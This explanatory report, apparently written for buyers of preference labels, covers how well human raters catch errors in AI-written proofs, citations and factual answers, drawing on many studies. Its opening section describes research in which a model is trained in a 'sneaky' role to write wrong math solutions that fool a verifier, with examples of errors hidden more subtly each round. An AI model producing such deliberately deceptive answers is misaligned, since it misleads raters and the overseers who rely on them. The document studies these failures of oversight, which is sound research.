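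To make the verifier harder to fool, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did. After each round, they added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data, so the model had to find new ways to deceive it.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In a sneaky solution from the first round, the model correctly calculates that Shawna is 9 but gives 5 × 9 as 36. Two rounds later, it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a rater who only redoes the arithmetic will accept the solution. To find the error, the rater has to reread the problem and see that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five times.

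Another late solution concerns two flatmates who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. The model calculates 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then sensibly explains that nobody can buy part of a gallon and rounds up to four, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. A hurried reader may miss the division error because the explanation of the rounding is sound.

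The researchers asked GPT-4 to score short portions of these solutions. In later rounds, the worst portion was still clearly flawed but the average score rose, which means the errors were confined to a smaller part of the text.

Contractors judged sneaky solutions fairly well in the early rounds and less well in later ones. This was a pilot with ten contractors, who had at most one minute per solution, and the researchers call it potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their verdicts. Practice should have made the later solutions easier to judge, but tiredness would have lowered accuracy even if the errors had been no subtler. The pilot gives reason to expect that raters catch fewer well-hidden errors, but it is too weak to show how many fewer.

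### Choosing convincing wrong solutions for step labels

Some developers want to show raters the wrong solutions that look best. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI asked raters to label each step of solutions to competition problems as positive, negative, or, if the step was ambiguous, neutral. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct.

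They chose solutions for labelling as follows:

1. They sampled many solutions to each problem from one model.
2. They compared each final answer with the known one and looked for solutions that ended wrongly.
3. Among these, they picked the ones that the current reward model scored highest.
4. They sent these to raters, retrained the reward model on the new labels at several points, and repeated the selection.

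A solution with a wrong final answer normally contains at least one wrong step. If the reward model still scores the solution highly, it must be scoring that step too highly, and a rater's label can correct that score. If the model gives a wrong step a 95% chance of being right, a negative label produces a loss of −log 0.05, or 3.0. If it gives the step only a 10% chance, the loss is 0.11 and the label changes the model very little. The model already gives most obvious errors a low chance of being right.

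"Convincing" here means convincing to the reward model. A step that fools the reward model may also fool a rater, and if she marks it positive, her label reinforces the model's mistake instead of correcting it. Knowing the final answer helps catch some of these errors. If a solution's final answer doesn't match the answer key but a rater has marked every step positive, either she missed an error or the key is wrong. To get a first estimate of how often raters miss errors, a buyer can count these cases without commissioning further expert review. The count doesn't include cases where a rater marks the wrong step as the error.

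Finding the error was also easier for these raters than for someone without the correct answer. A screenshot of the labelling interface shows the answer beside the problem, so a rater could tell whether there was a mistake to look for. Selecting solutions by their final answer also leaves out those that reach the right answer through wrong steps, like the cancelled sixes.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. Their estimate comes from a simulation in which a large reward model replaced the human raters, because repeating the comparison with people would have cost too much. The gain with human raters could be smaller if the wrong solutions that a reward model scores highly also take people longer to check or lead them to make more mistakes.

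Raters labelled steps only up to the first error. This took about as much work as judging the whole solution, because a rater who can't rely on a final answer has to find a wrong step before she can justify rejecting the solution. Stopping at the first error also suits proofs, since the steps after a false one often depend on it.

### Mathematicians who disagree about a proof

Research mathematicians hired as raters may still disagree about whether a proof is valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, so a supplier could raise the acceptance rate for arguments like this one by recruiting more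 applied mathematicians.

Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, probably because they could point to a particular gap.

Mathematicians agree more about typical proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to evaluate. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded these as unusual and expected colleagues to disagree about them.

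The two studies are compatible if mathematicians disagree mainly about arguments that leave something out. Every written proof omits steps that the writer thinks a reader can supply, and mathematicians differ on how much a writer may omit. A buyer of preference labels also needs to know what share of experts would notice a hidden error in an invalid proof, which is hard to infer from their consensus on valid ones.

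If 70% of experts would accept a given argument, two experts chosen at random agree about it only 58% of the time. A reference verdict from one expert therefore depends heavily on which expert the buyer hired. Two raters can disagree even when both understand every line, so the buyer should state in advance the standard an argument must meet, for example that a second-year student must be able to follow each step without looking anything up.

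*The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* found that mathematicians' verdicts on identical arguments also depended on who had supposedly written them. Researchers interviewed nine mathematicians about six arguments and attributed the arguments either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates. Nine interviews can't establish the size of the effect, but a rater who knows that a language model wrote a proof may similarly read it more or less charitably than one who doesn't.

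When doing research, few mathematicians read a colleague's paper from beginning to end. Most look for ideas they can use, and may trust the rest because others have read it. This is a reasonable way to use a published theorem, but not to judge a model's proof, which nobody else has read. A rater who reads this way may skip a routine calculation that contains a sign error.

### Grading proofs written by models

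A model's success on final answers is a poor guide to how well it writes proofs. *Proof or Bluff* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that demands full proofs. Reasoning models already did very well in contests that score only the final answer, but the researchers found that they were substantially limited in their ability to write rigorous proofs.

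Human graders can judge model-written proofs well. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), they correctly judged whether a proof was valid 90.4% of the time, with a margin of 2.6 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 89.3%, too close to the human figure to distinguish, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the weakest model listed, scored 70.6%. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

An accuracy of 90.4% is consistent with a wide range of false acceptance rates. If half the proofs in a set are wrong, the graders could be accepting anywhere from none of the wrong proofs, if every error rejects a correct proof, to 19% of them, if every error accepts a wrong one. If only a quarter of the proofs are wrong, the upper limit is 38%. Some of the graders' apparent errors may also be mistakes in the reference verdicts.

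Research problems are harder to grade because few people know enough to follow the argument. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten problems set by specialists, at least two of which had taken their authors years to solve. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts these problems with short-answer and competition problems and says that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

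### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, more such proofs appeared than the available experts could read. On the 6th, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The company warned that results without a formal, machine-checked proof could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof.

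OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

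Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Either way, any review before publication missed the error.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the cases in which someone found a fatal error within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no formal proof.

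Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The number of failures matters because even careful reviewers will accept many wrong proofs if they have to check enough of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes correct proofs for 300 of 4,000 problems and wrong ones for the other 3,700. Reviewers who accept every correct proof and only 2% of the wrong ones will accept 74 wrong proofs, about 20% of all the proofs they accept. If the model instead reports that it has no proof for most of the 3,700, a much smaller share of the accepted proofs will be wrong.

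Reading every manuscript closely is hardly feasible. Assuming 20 hours per manuscript for illustration, one specialist would need about eight years of full-time work to read the remaining 719. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company was withholding the text while five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Reading it once, at an hour a page, would take about seven months of full-time work.

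### What a formal check settles

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. If the check succeeds, the formal theorem follows from the definitions in the file and Lean's standard axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how convincing it looks. This assumes that the file contains no placeholder for a missing proof and no added axioms.

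People still have to decide whether the formal theorem is the one they meant. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved for centuries, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model writes a Lean file in which the definition of "prime" accidentally covers every odd number. The formal theorem is then trivial, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1, and Lean will accept the proof. The theorem will still look right, so a person has to read the definition to find the mistake.

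Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, so formal proof can save experts a lot of work. But whoever reads them has to know both Lean and the subject, and can still overlook a wrong definition. A successful check also doesn't show that a result is new or worth having.

A Lean proof also does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. OpenAI's September 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came with a Lean proof that the company described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, which is a weaker result, and its proof uses a different calculation.

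They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two different proofs. The difference hardly matters to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the four-derivative lemma in her own work is relying on a statement that the Lean check did not cover.

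The same gap can appear in a preference label. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for a Lean version, and it returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. A rater who took the successful Lean check to mean that the written answer was correct would have approved a proof that she could have refuted by setting x to 0.

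## Factual claims and citations

A citation can mislead a rater much as a successful Lean check can. The source may be real and on the right subject but not support the sentence that cites it. The rater can find this out only by opening the source, and people who use AI answers rarely open sources.

### The steps of a check

To check a cited sentence, a rater has to:

1. find the claim and the citation that belongs to it
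2. open the source
3. locate the passage that bears on the claim
4. decide whether the passage supports the claim
5. decide whether the source is sound

A rater who reads only the claim knows only that the model attached a citation to it. If she opens the source, she learns that it exists and what it is about. She has to read the relevant passage to tell whether it supports the claim. Even if it does, the claim may be false, because the source may be wrong.

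Matching claims to citations can take work. In the long research reports that AI agents now write, a sentence's citation may appear in an earlier sentence or paragraph, or in a list at the end, according to the annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). Support can also come from several sources at once. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. One cited page mentions only the first benefit and another only the second, so a rater has to read both to see that they jointly support the sentence.

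### A real page that does not support the claim

Liu and colleagues also show an answer about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. One sentence credits Webb with the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star, and with an image of the Pillars of Creation, a region where stars form. The first of the two citations after it leads to a NASA page headlined "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet". Researchers had used the telescope to confirm that a planet exists, not to take the first picture of one.

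The table estimates how long a rater would need to discover this. The times are invented, for a 750-word page and a rater who reads 250 words a minute.

| Step | What the rater does | Minutes | What she knows if she stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the claim | Separates the two claims and matches them to the citations | 0.5 | The claim has a citation |
| Open the source | Sees a NASA page about Webb and an exoplanet | 0.5 | The source is real and on topic |
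| Locate the passage | Reads the page, looking for a first image | 3 | The page mentions no such image |
| Decide on support | Rereads the closest passage, about confirming a planet | 1 | The source does not support the claim |

The full check takes five minutes, which is as long as some of the Google and Outlier contractors had for a whole task. A rater who gives up after one minute has seen a NASA page about the right telescope and the right kind of object, and will probably accept the sentence. NASA's reliability doesn't help, because the page doesn't make the claim. To find out whether the claim is false rather than just unsupported, she would have to look for other sources.

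A rater can reject a program after one failing run, but she has to read a whole source to conclude that it doesn't support a claim. If it does support the claim, she can stop as soon as she finds the relevant passage. On a 750-word page where the passage is equally likely to be anywhere, finding it takes a minute and a half on average, while confirming that it is missing takes three minutes. For a 10,000-word study, the figures are 20 and 40 minutes. Searching for a keyword is quicker but can miss a passage that uses different words. A rater who is short of time therefore has a reason to accept a claim without finding support for it.

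### How often people open the sources

The largest recent measurement comes from ordinary web use. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of the results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to these pages. The researchers counted at most three sources per summary and collected the summaries in April, after the searches, so the figure is approximate. Nobody had asked these people to check anything, and many probably wanted only a quick answer.

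People who are asked to judge accuracy open more sources, though still not many. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning references in the instructions. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Their satisfaction with most systems was above 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. The study was small and preliminary, and a student who already knew the answer had no need to open a source.

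In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to rate their trust in a chatbot's answers and recorded whether they checked the citations. Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, was enough to count as a check.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most said they verified AI answers at least some of the time. This is compatible with the low rates above. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, but about 90% of the answers with citations went unchecked. Even if all of a supplier's raters say they check sources, most of their labels may rest on sources they didn't open.

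*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference labels for an early assistant. The company told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only helpful and honest answers. But the researchers did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and report that the workers often preferred answers containing links that did not work, even though they could have checked a link by clicking it.

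Dead links should be less common now that many models search the web before answering, though Ouyang and Narechania still had to allow for invented and inaccessible references in answers from July 2025. Raters with clear instructions and enough time may also open far more sources than the people in these studies did. A buyer can check this by recording which links raters open and for how long. A rater who never opened a link can't have checked the citation, though opening it doesn't prove that the rater read the page.

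### What an unopened citation signals

A citation that the reader has not opened, like specific detail, is weaker evidence in a language model's answer than in human writing, where an author who invents a citation may be caught. Readers may still assume that someone has probably checked any claim they could check themselves.

Ding and colleagues tested how much citations affect trust. Participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers cut the answers to three sentences and randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one, or five. Some saw links from a web search for the text of the answer, while others saw links retrieved for other people's questions.

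Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random, though random links increased trust less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The relevant links were the top search results, which were on topic but did not necessarily support the answer, so the increase in trust was not a response to proven support.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The researchers take this as a sign that people check when they are already suspicious, although what participants found may also have lowered their trust.

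Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Information about sources had only a small effect on how people judged an answer, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. Raters normally submit their labels without learning whether the answer is correct, so for them the effect remains.

### Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how citations relate to votes between two answers, which are closer to preference labels than ratings of trust are. The paper describes a public website where a user asks a question, two anonymous models search the web and answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025.

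The researchers added features of the answers, such as length, to the Bradley–Terry model. Each feature's coefficient measures how strongly a difference in that feature between two answers is associated with the vote. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer wins if it is one unit higher in that feature, on the study's normalised scale, and the two answers are otherwise equal.

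| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting citations were. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes.

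These are correlations. An answer with more citations may rest on more research, and users may have voted for the better answer without looking at the citations. This could easily explain the coefficient for supporting citations, but it explains the coefficient for irrelevant citations less well, unless irrelevant citations tend to appear in answers that are better in other ways.

An AI model judged which citations were irrelevant in a sample of about 800 conversations, and some of its judgments may be wrong. Many of the irrelevant citations looked plausible, because the page was loosely related to the claim or the claim differed subtly from the page's content, as in the Webb example. A user who glanced at such a page could easily think it supported the claim.

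The voters also differ from paid raters in that they had asked the questions themselves and knew what they wanted, but had no duty to check anything. Miroyan and colleagues do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Only about a fifth of the requests were simple factual questions. Many of the others asked for analysis or recommendations, where a longer answer with more sources may really be more useful.

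The two studies seem to disagree about whether extra citations help, since Ding and colleagues found no difference between one citation and five. Their participants saw all the citations attached to a three-sentence answer. Answers in *Search Arena* were much longer, often several hundred words, and cited about six sources on average. In a longer answer, extra citations can cover additional claims, so they may make the answer look more thorough rather than repetitive.

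### Accurate citations in less useful answers

Answers with better citations can also get lower ratings. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that used a language model to write answers. Trained annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how helpful and informative it was, then checked whether each citation supported its sentence.

| System | Perceived usefulness | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
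|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Average | 4.50 | 74.5% | 51.5% |

Perceived usefulness and citation accuracy had a correlation of −0.96. This correlation is not conclusive, because it compares only four averages and depends heavily on Bing Chat and YouChat. Of the two systems in the middle, perplexity.ai scored slightly higher on both measures.

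The citations did not influence the usefulness ratings, because the annotators gave those ratings before seeing any citations. The researchers attribute the pattern to some systems copying or closely paraphrasing the pages they cited. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question, and the annotators had good reason to rate answers lower when it did not. Bing Chat, for example, copied statements about biological evolution when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society.

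Usefulness and accurate citation are therefore separate qualities, so a buyer who needs both has to ask about each. YouChat would have ranked first on overall usefulness alone, although barely one in nine of its sentences was fully supported by its citations.

These systems are outdated, and the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But even a low error rate per citation affects many answers. If an answer has six citations, each with an independent 74.5% chance of supporting its sentence, the chance that all six do so is only 17%. At 95% per citation, more than a quarter of such answers still contain at least one citation that doesn't support its sentence.

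The annotators spent about four minutes checking each answer with citations and rating its usefulness, and earned $1 per answer. They had passed a qualification test and received personal feedback on it. The form showed each sentence with its citations and asked them to paste in the sentences that supported their verdict. Even so, two annotators agreed only 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence. A buyer who commissions such checks should expect disagreements about partial support and have a second person review some of the verdicts.

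### Whether the source is sound

Liu and colleagues measured whether sources supported sentences, not whether the sentences were true. A blog post that gives the wrong date for a treaty fully supports an answer that repeats the date. To catch the error, a rater has to judge whether the blog is reliable or find a better source, which takes more time.

The type of source cited had small associations with votes in *Search Arena*. After accounting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that users tended to favour answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. This doesn't show that users misjudged reliability, because when the researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia, the articles were sometimes too broad for the question or not recent enough for news.

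A reference can name a respectable publisher and still have little relevance. Ouyang and Narechania scored references from 1 to 4 on several qualities, and those from Qwen, a model by Alibaba, averaged 3.22 for source authority but only 2.03 for relevance. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, which automatically gave a missing page the lowest mark for relevance but could still give it credit for its apparent publisher. A rater who looks only at the name in a link can also give credit to a missing page.

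A named source may help to mislead a reward model too. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing. The other cited usa.gov as its source and gave the total number of electors as 270 and the number of votes needed to win as at least 250. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. That answer was also longer and more detailed, so the mention of usa.gov may not have been decisive. In addition, researchers had written both answers by hand, whereas the reward models had been trained only on answers written by AI models.

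### Factual errors in fluent answers

Raters can overlook weak factual knowledge even without citations to reassure them. In 2023, several developers trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT and reported that these models were nearly as good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such models and compared them with ChatGPT in two ways.

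71 crowdworkers compared answers to 255 requests without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then gave the models standard tests. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the larger model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it was trained to imitate ChatGPT, which scored 31.

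Imitation changed the model's style much more than its knowledge. GPT-4 judged 57% of the model's answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 98% afterwards. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. The researchers conclude that crowdworkers without specialist knowledge or a lot of time can miss the factual errors in such answers. Hosking and his co-authors also found that an assertive tone makes raters report fewer factual errors.

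The 70% is not a false acceptance rate, because it includes ties and the 255 requests were not the questions in the factual test. Many of the requests asked for writing or ideas, where a rater could sensibly prefer the imitation. The study shows that high ratings on a general mix of requests can hide a large gap in factual knowledge. A buyer who cares about facts should therefore also test models on a separate set of questions with known answers.

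*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) compared crowdworkers' verdicts on individual factual claims with those of a language model that could search the web. On a sample of claims where the two disagreed, the model was right far more often. This suggests that a web search could have corrected many of the crowdworkers' mistakes. It doesn't give their overall error rate, because the sample excludes claims on which they and the model agreed.

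## Choosing raters: what expertise adds

A web search helps a rater only if she knows what to search for. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee et al., 2025), nine eye surgeons corrected GPT-4o's draft answers to questions about cataract surgery. One draft included an instruction not to eat for six hours beforehand. A surgeon flagged this as wrong because the operation normally uses local anaesthetic, so two hours is enough and a light breakfast is fine. A rater without medical training who looked up fasting before surgery could easily find a six-hour rule meant for general anaesthetics and approve the draft.

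The case for hiring specialists rests on examples like this. A specialist has a better idea of which claims to doubt, so she spends her time checking those. She already knows some of the facts and can check them without opening a source. Even when she checks nothing, her impression is more likely to favour the right answer.

The argument against relying on credentials is that a qualified rater may not apply what she knows to the answer she is judging. She may have only the same few minutes as everyone else, or be given questions outside her speciality. If a fluent answer agrees with most of what she knows, she may also accept the rest without much thought.

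### Translators and crowdworkers

Crowdworkers and professional translators have scored the same translations on the same scale, which allows a direct test of what expertise adds. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used news articles translated from English into German and from Chinese into English, with ten versions for each language pair, some by people and the rest by machines. Both groups scored each short segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

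A separate team of professionals marked up to five errors in each segment, and the researchers used these marks as their reference. A major error usually counted for five points and a minor error for one. The table shows average scores for five of the ten German versions, with each version's rank in brackets.

| German version | Crowdworkers | Professionals | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
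| Human B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 |
| Human, paraphrased | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 |
| Best machine | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 |

The crowdworkers could tell the best version from the worst, but their average scores spanned less than half a point, compared with 1.84 points for the professionals. They also ranked two machine translations above the human paraphrase, which had fewer errors. Linguists had written the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate.

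For the Chinese articles, the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations at the top and that machine translation seventh. The crowdworkers' scores for first and seventh place differed by only 0.08 points, so chance may explain part of their ranking.

The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowdworkers one. More ratings would have made the crowdworkers' averages steadier, but probably would not have widened the gaps between good and bad translations. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the translators' knowledge from the effect of how carefully they worked. The reference also came from translators, so it reflects their profession's standards.

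Some knowledge of languages was not enough by itself. The German versions already had official scores from an annual translation contest, whose raters, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked the paraphrased human version last of the ten. However, they had rated only part of the text, and their scores went through a different procedure.

Professionals were also less reliable on single segments than on whole systems. For individual segments, the correlation between their 0-to-6 scores and the error points was about 0.5, measured by Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, this means the two methods ordered about 75% of segment pairs the same way. A preference label judges one pair, so this figure is a better guide for someone buying labels than the near-agreement on whole systems.

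The six professionals who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations also differed in strictness. The strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, although they had similar amounts of work and the same number of segments from each system. Strictness matters less when a rater compares two answers, because a strict rater is strict with both. When raters score answers one at a time, a buyer should avoid giving one model's answers to the strict rater and another's to the lenient one.

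### Surgeons who left drafts unchanged

The surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study each performed at least ten cataract operations a week, so the questions were well within their speciality. When they could edit the drafts, they changed only 34 of 144. They spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft overall and 50 on those they edited, which works out to about 21 on those they left unchanged. Reading a typical draft of about 60 words takes 14 of those 21 seconds.

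Most of the unchanged drafts were probably good. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated the answers from this condition as more accurate than those colleagues had written from scratch. They judged seven of the 144 answers harmful, compared with 14 of those written from scratch. The study has no reference verdicts, so we can't calculate a catch rate from it.

A rater can have the knowledge and time to correct an answer and still leave it unchanged. One draft said that patients could wash their hair a week after surgery. A surgeon who would have told them to wait two weeks left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". He had noticed the difference but set a high bar for corrections. A buyer can address this by stating in the instructions which departures from normal practice count as errors.

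Experts can report many more errors when their task is to look for them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed 100 AI-drafted replies to patients, using the medical record and a list of 59 kinds of error, and flagged 57 of the replies. This result is not comparable with the surgeons' 34 edits in 144 drafts, because the messages were different and the researchers chose a sample in which software had already flagged about half the replies. But a buyer should expect doctors to report fewer errors when asked only whether a reply is acceptable than when given a list of errors to look for.

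### Reviewers who had almost two hours

Peer reviewers of medical papers have more time than most raters, and their whole task is to look for faults in other people's work. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major errors in its methods and five minor errors, all deliberately inserted. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

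According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers who had received training spent an average of 117 minutes on each paper, and those who had not spent 109. Reviewers can also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

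The BMJ reviewers who did not reject the papers found even fewer errors than those who did. So although some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper, as the OpenAI contractors may have done with programs, that can't be the main reason they missed errors. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

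A 30% catch rate per error is less alarming when a paper contains several errors, and the same is true of false claims in an answer. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each error, she misses a lone error 70% of the time but misses all of nine errors only 4% of the time. In practice the difference is smaller, because some errors are harder to find than others.

Training helped reviewers only a little. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. A summary on the site of ASAPbio, which promotes open peer review, reports that trained reviewers found significantly more major errors at first. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. All three papers they reviewed were seriously flawed, so the trial couldn't show whether training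 would also have led them to reject more sound papers.

Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. A buyer who trains raters should therefore retest them some months later, on both sound and flawed answers.

### Choosing specialists by their record

Among people who are already qualified, credentials do little to predict who will do the job well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 experienced reviewers for a medical journal and compared their backgrounds with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. According to *Peer Review*, an overview of the subject, no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted the reviewers' performance.

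Other data partly conflict with this. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that editors give higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology. Training in statistics provides skills that apply directly to many of the faults in medical papers, and academic rank does not guarantee those skills.

Both findings depend on editors' opinions of the reviews, and an editor may be impressed by a thorough-looking review that missed the main error. They also compare qualified reviewers with one another, so they don't show that a crowdworker would do as well as a doctor. The practical lesson is to shortlist raters by their qualifications, then test them before hiring. The experienced Python contractors who caught fewer seeded bugs than AI models did would have looked well qualified by their credentials, as would the pure and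 applied mathematicians who disagreed about whether a proof was valid.

*Problems with Peer Review* also proposes calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts, which would work for raters too. A supplier could test each specialist on 40 answers, half of them wrong according to reference verdicts. With 20 wrong answers, a catch rate near 50% has a margin of error of 22 percentage points either way, so this test can screen out a specialist who catches almost nothing but can't rank the rest. To rank them, the supplier has to keep adding test items during ordinary work.

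### Questions outside a rater's field

Specialist raters work as generalists when a question falls outside their field. Until December 2024, contractors rating Gemini's answers for GlobalLogic could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget, citing a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, wrote that contractors were then instructed to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they don't know the field. They could still skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing, or if it involved harmful content that required a special consent form.

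One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass tasks to someone better. Google replied that raters also give valuable feedback on style, format and other factors. A spokesperson said the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

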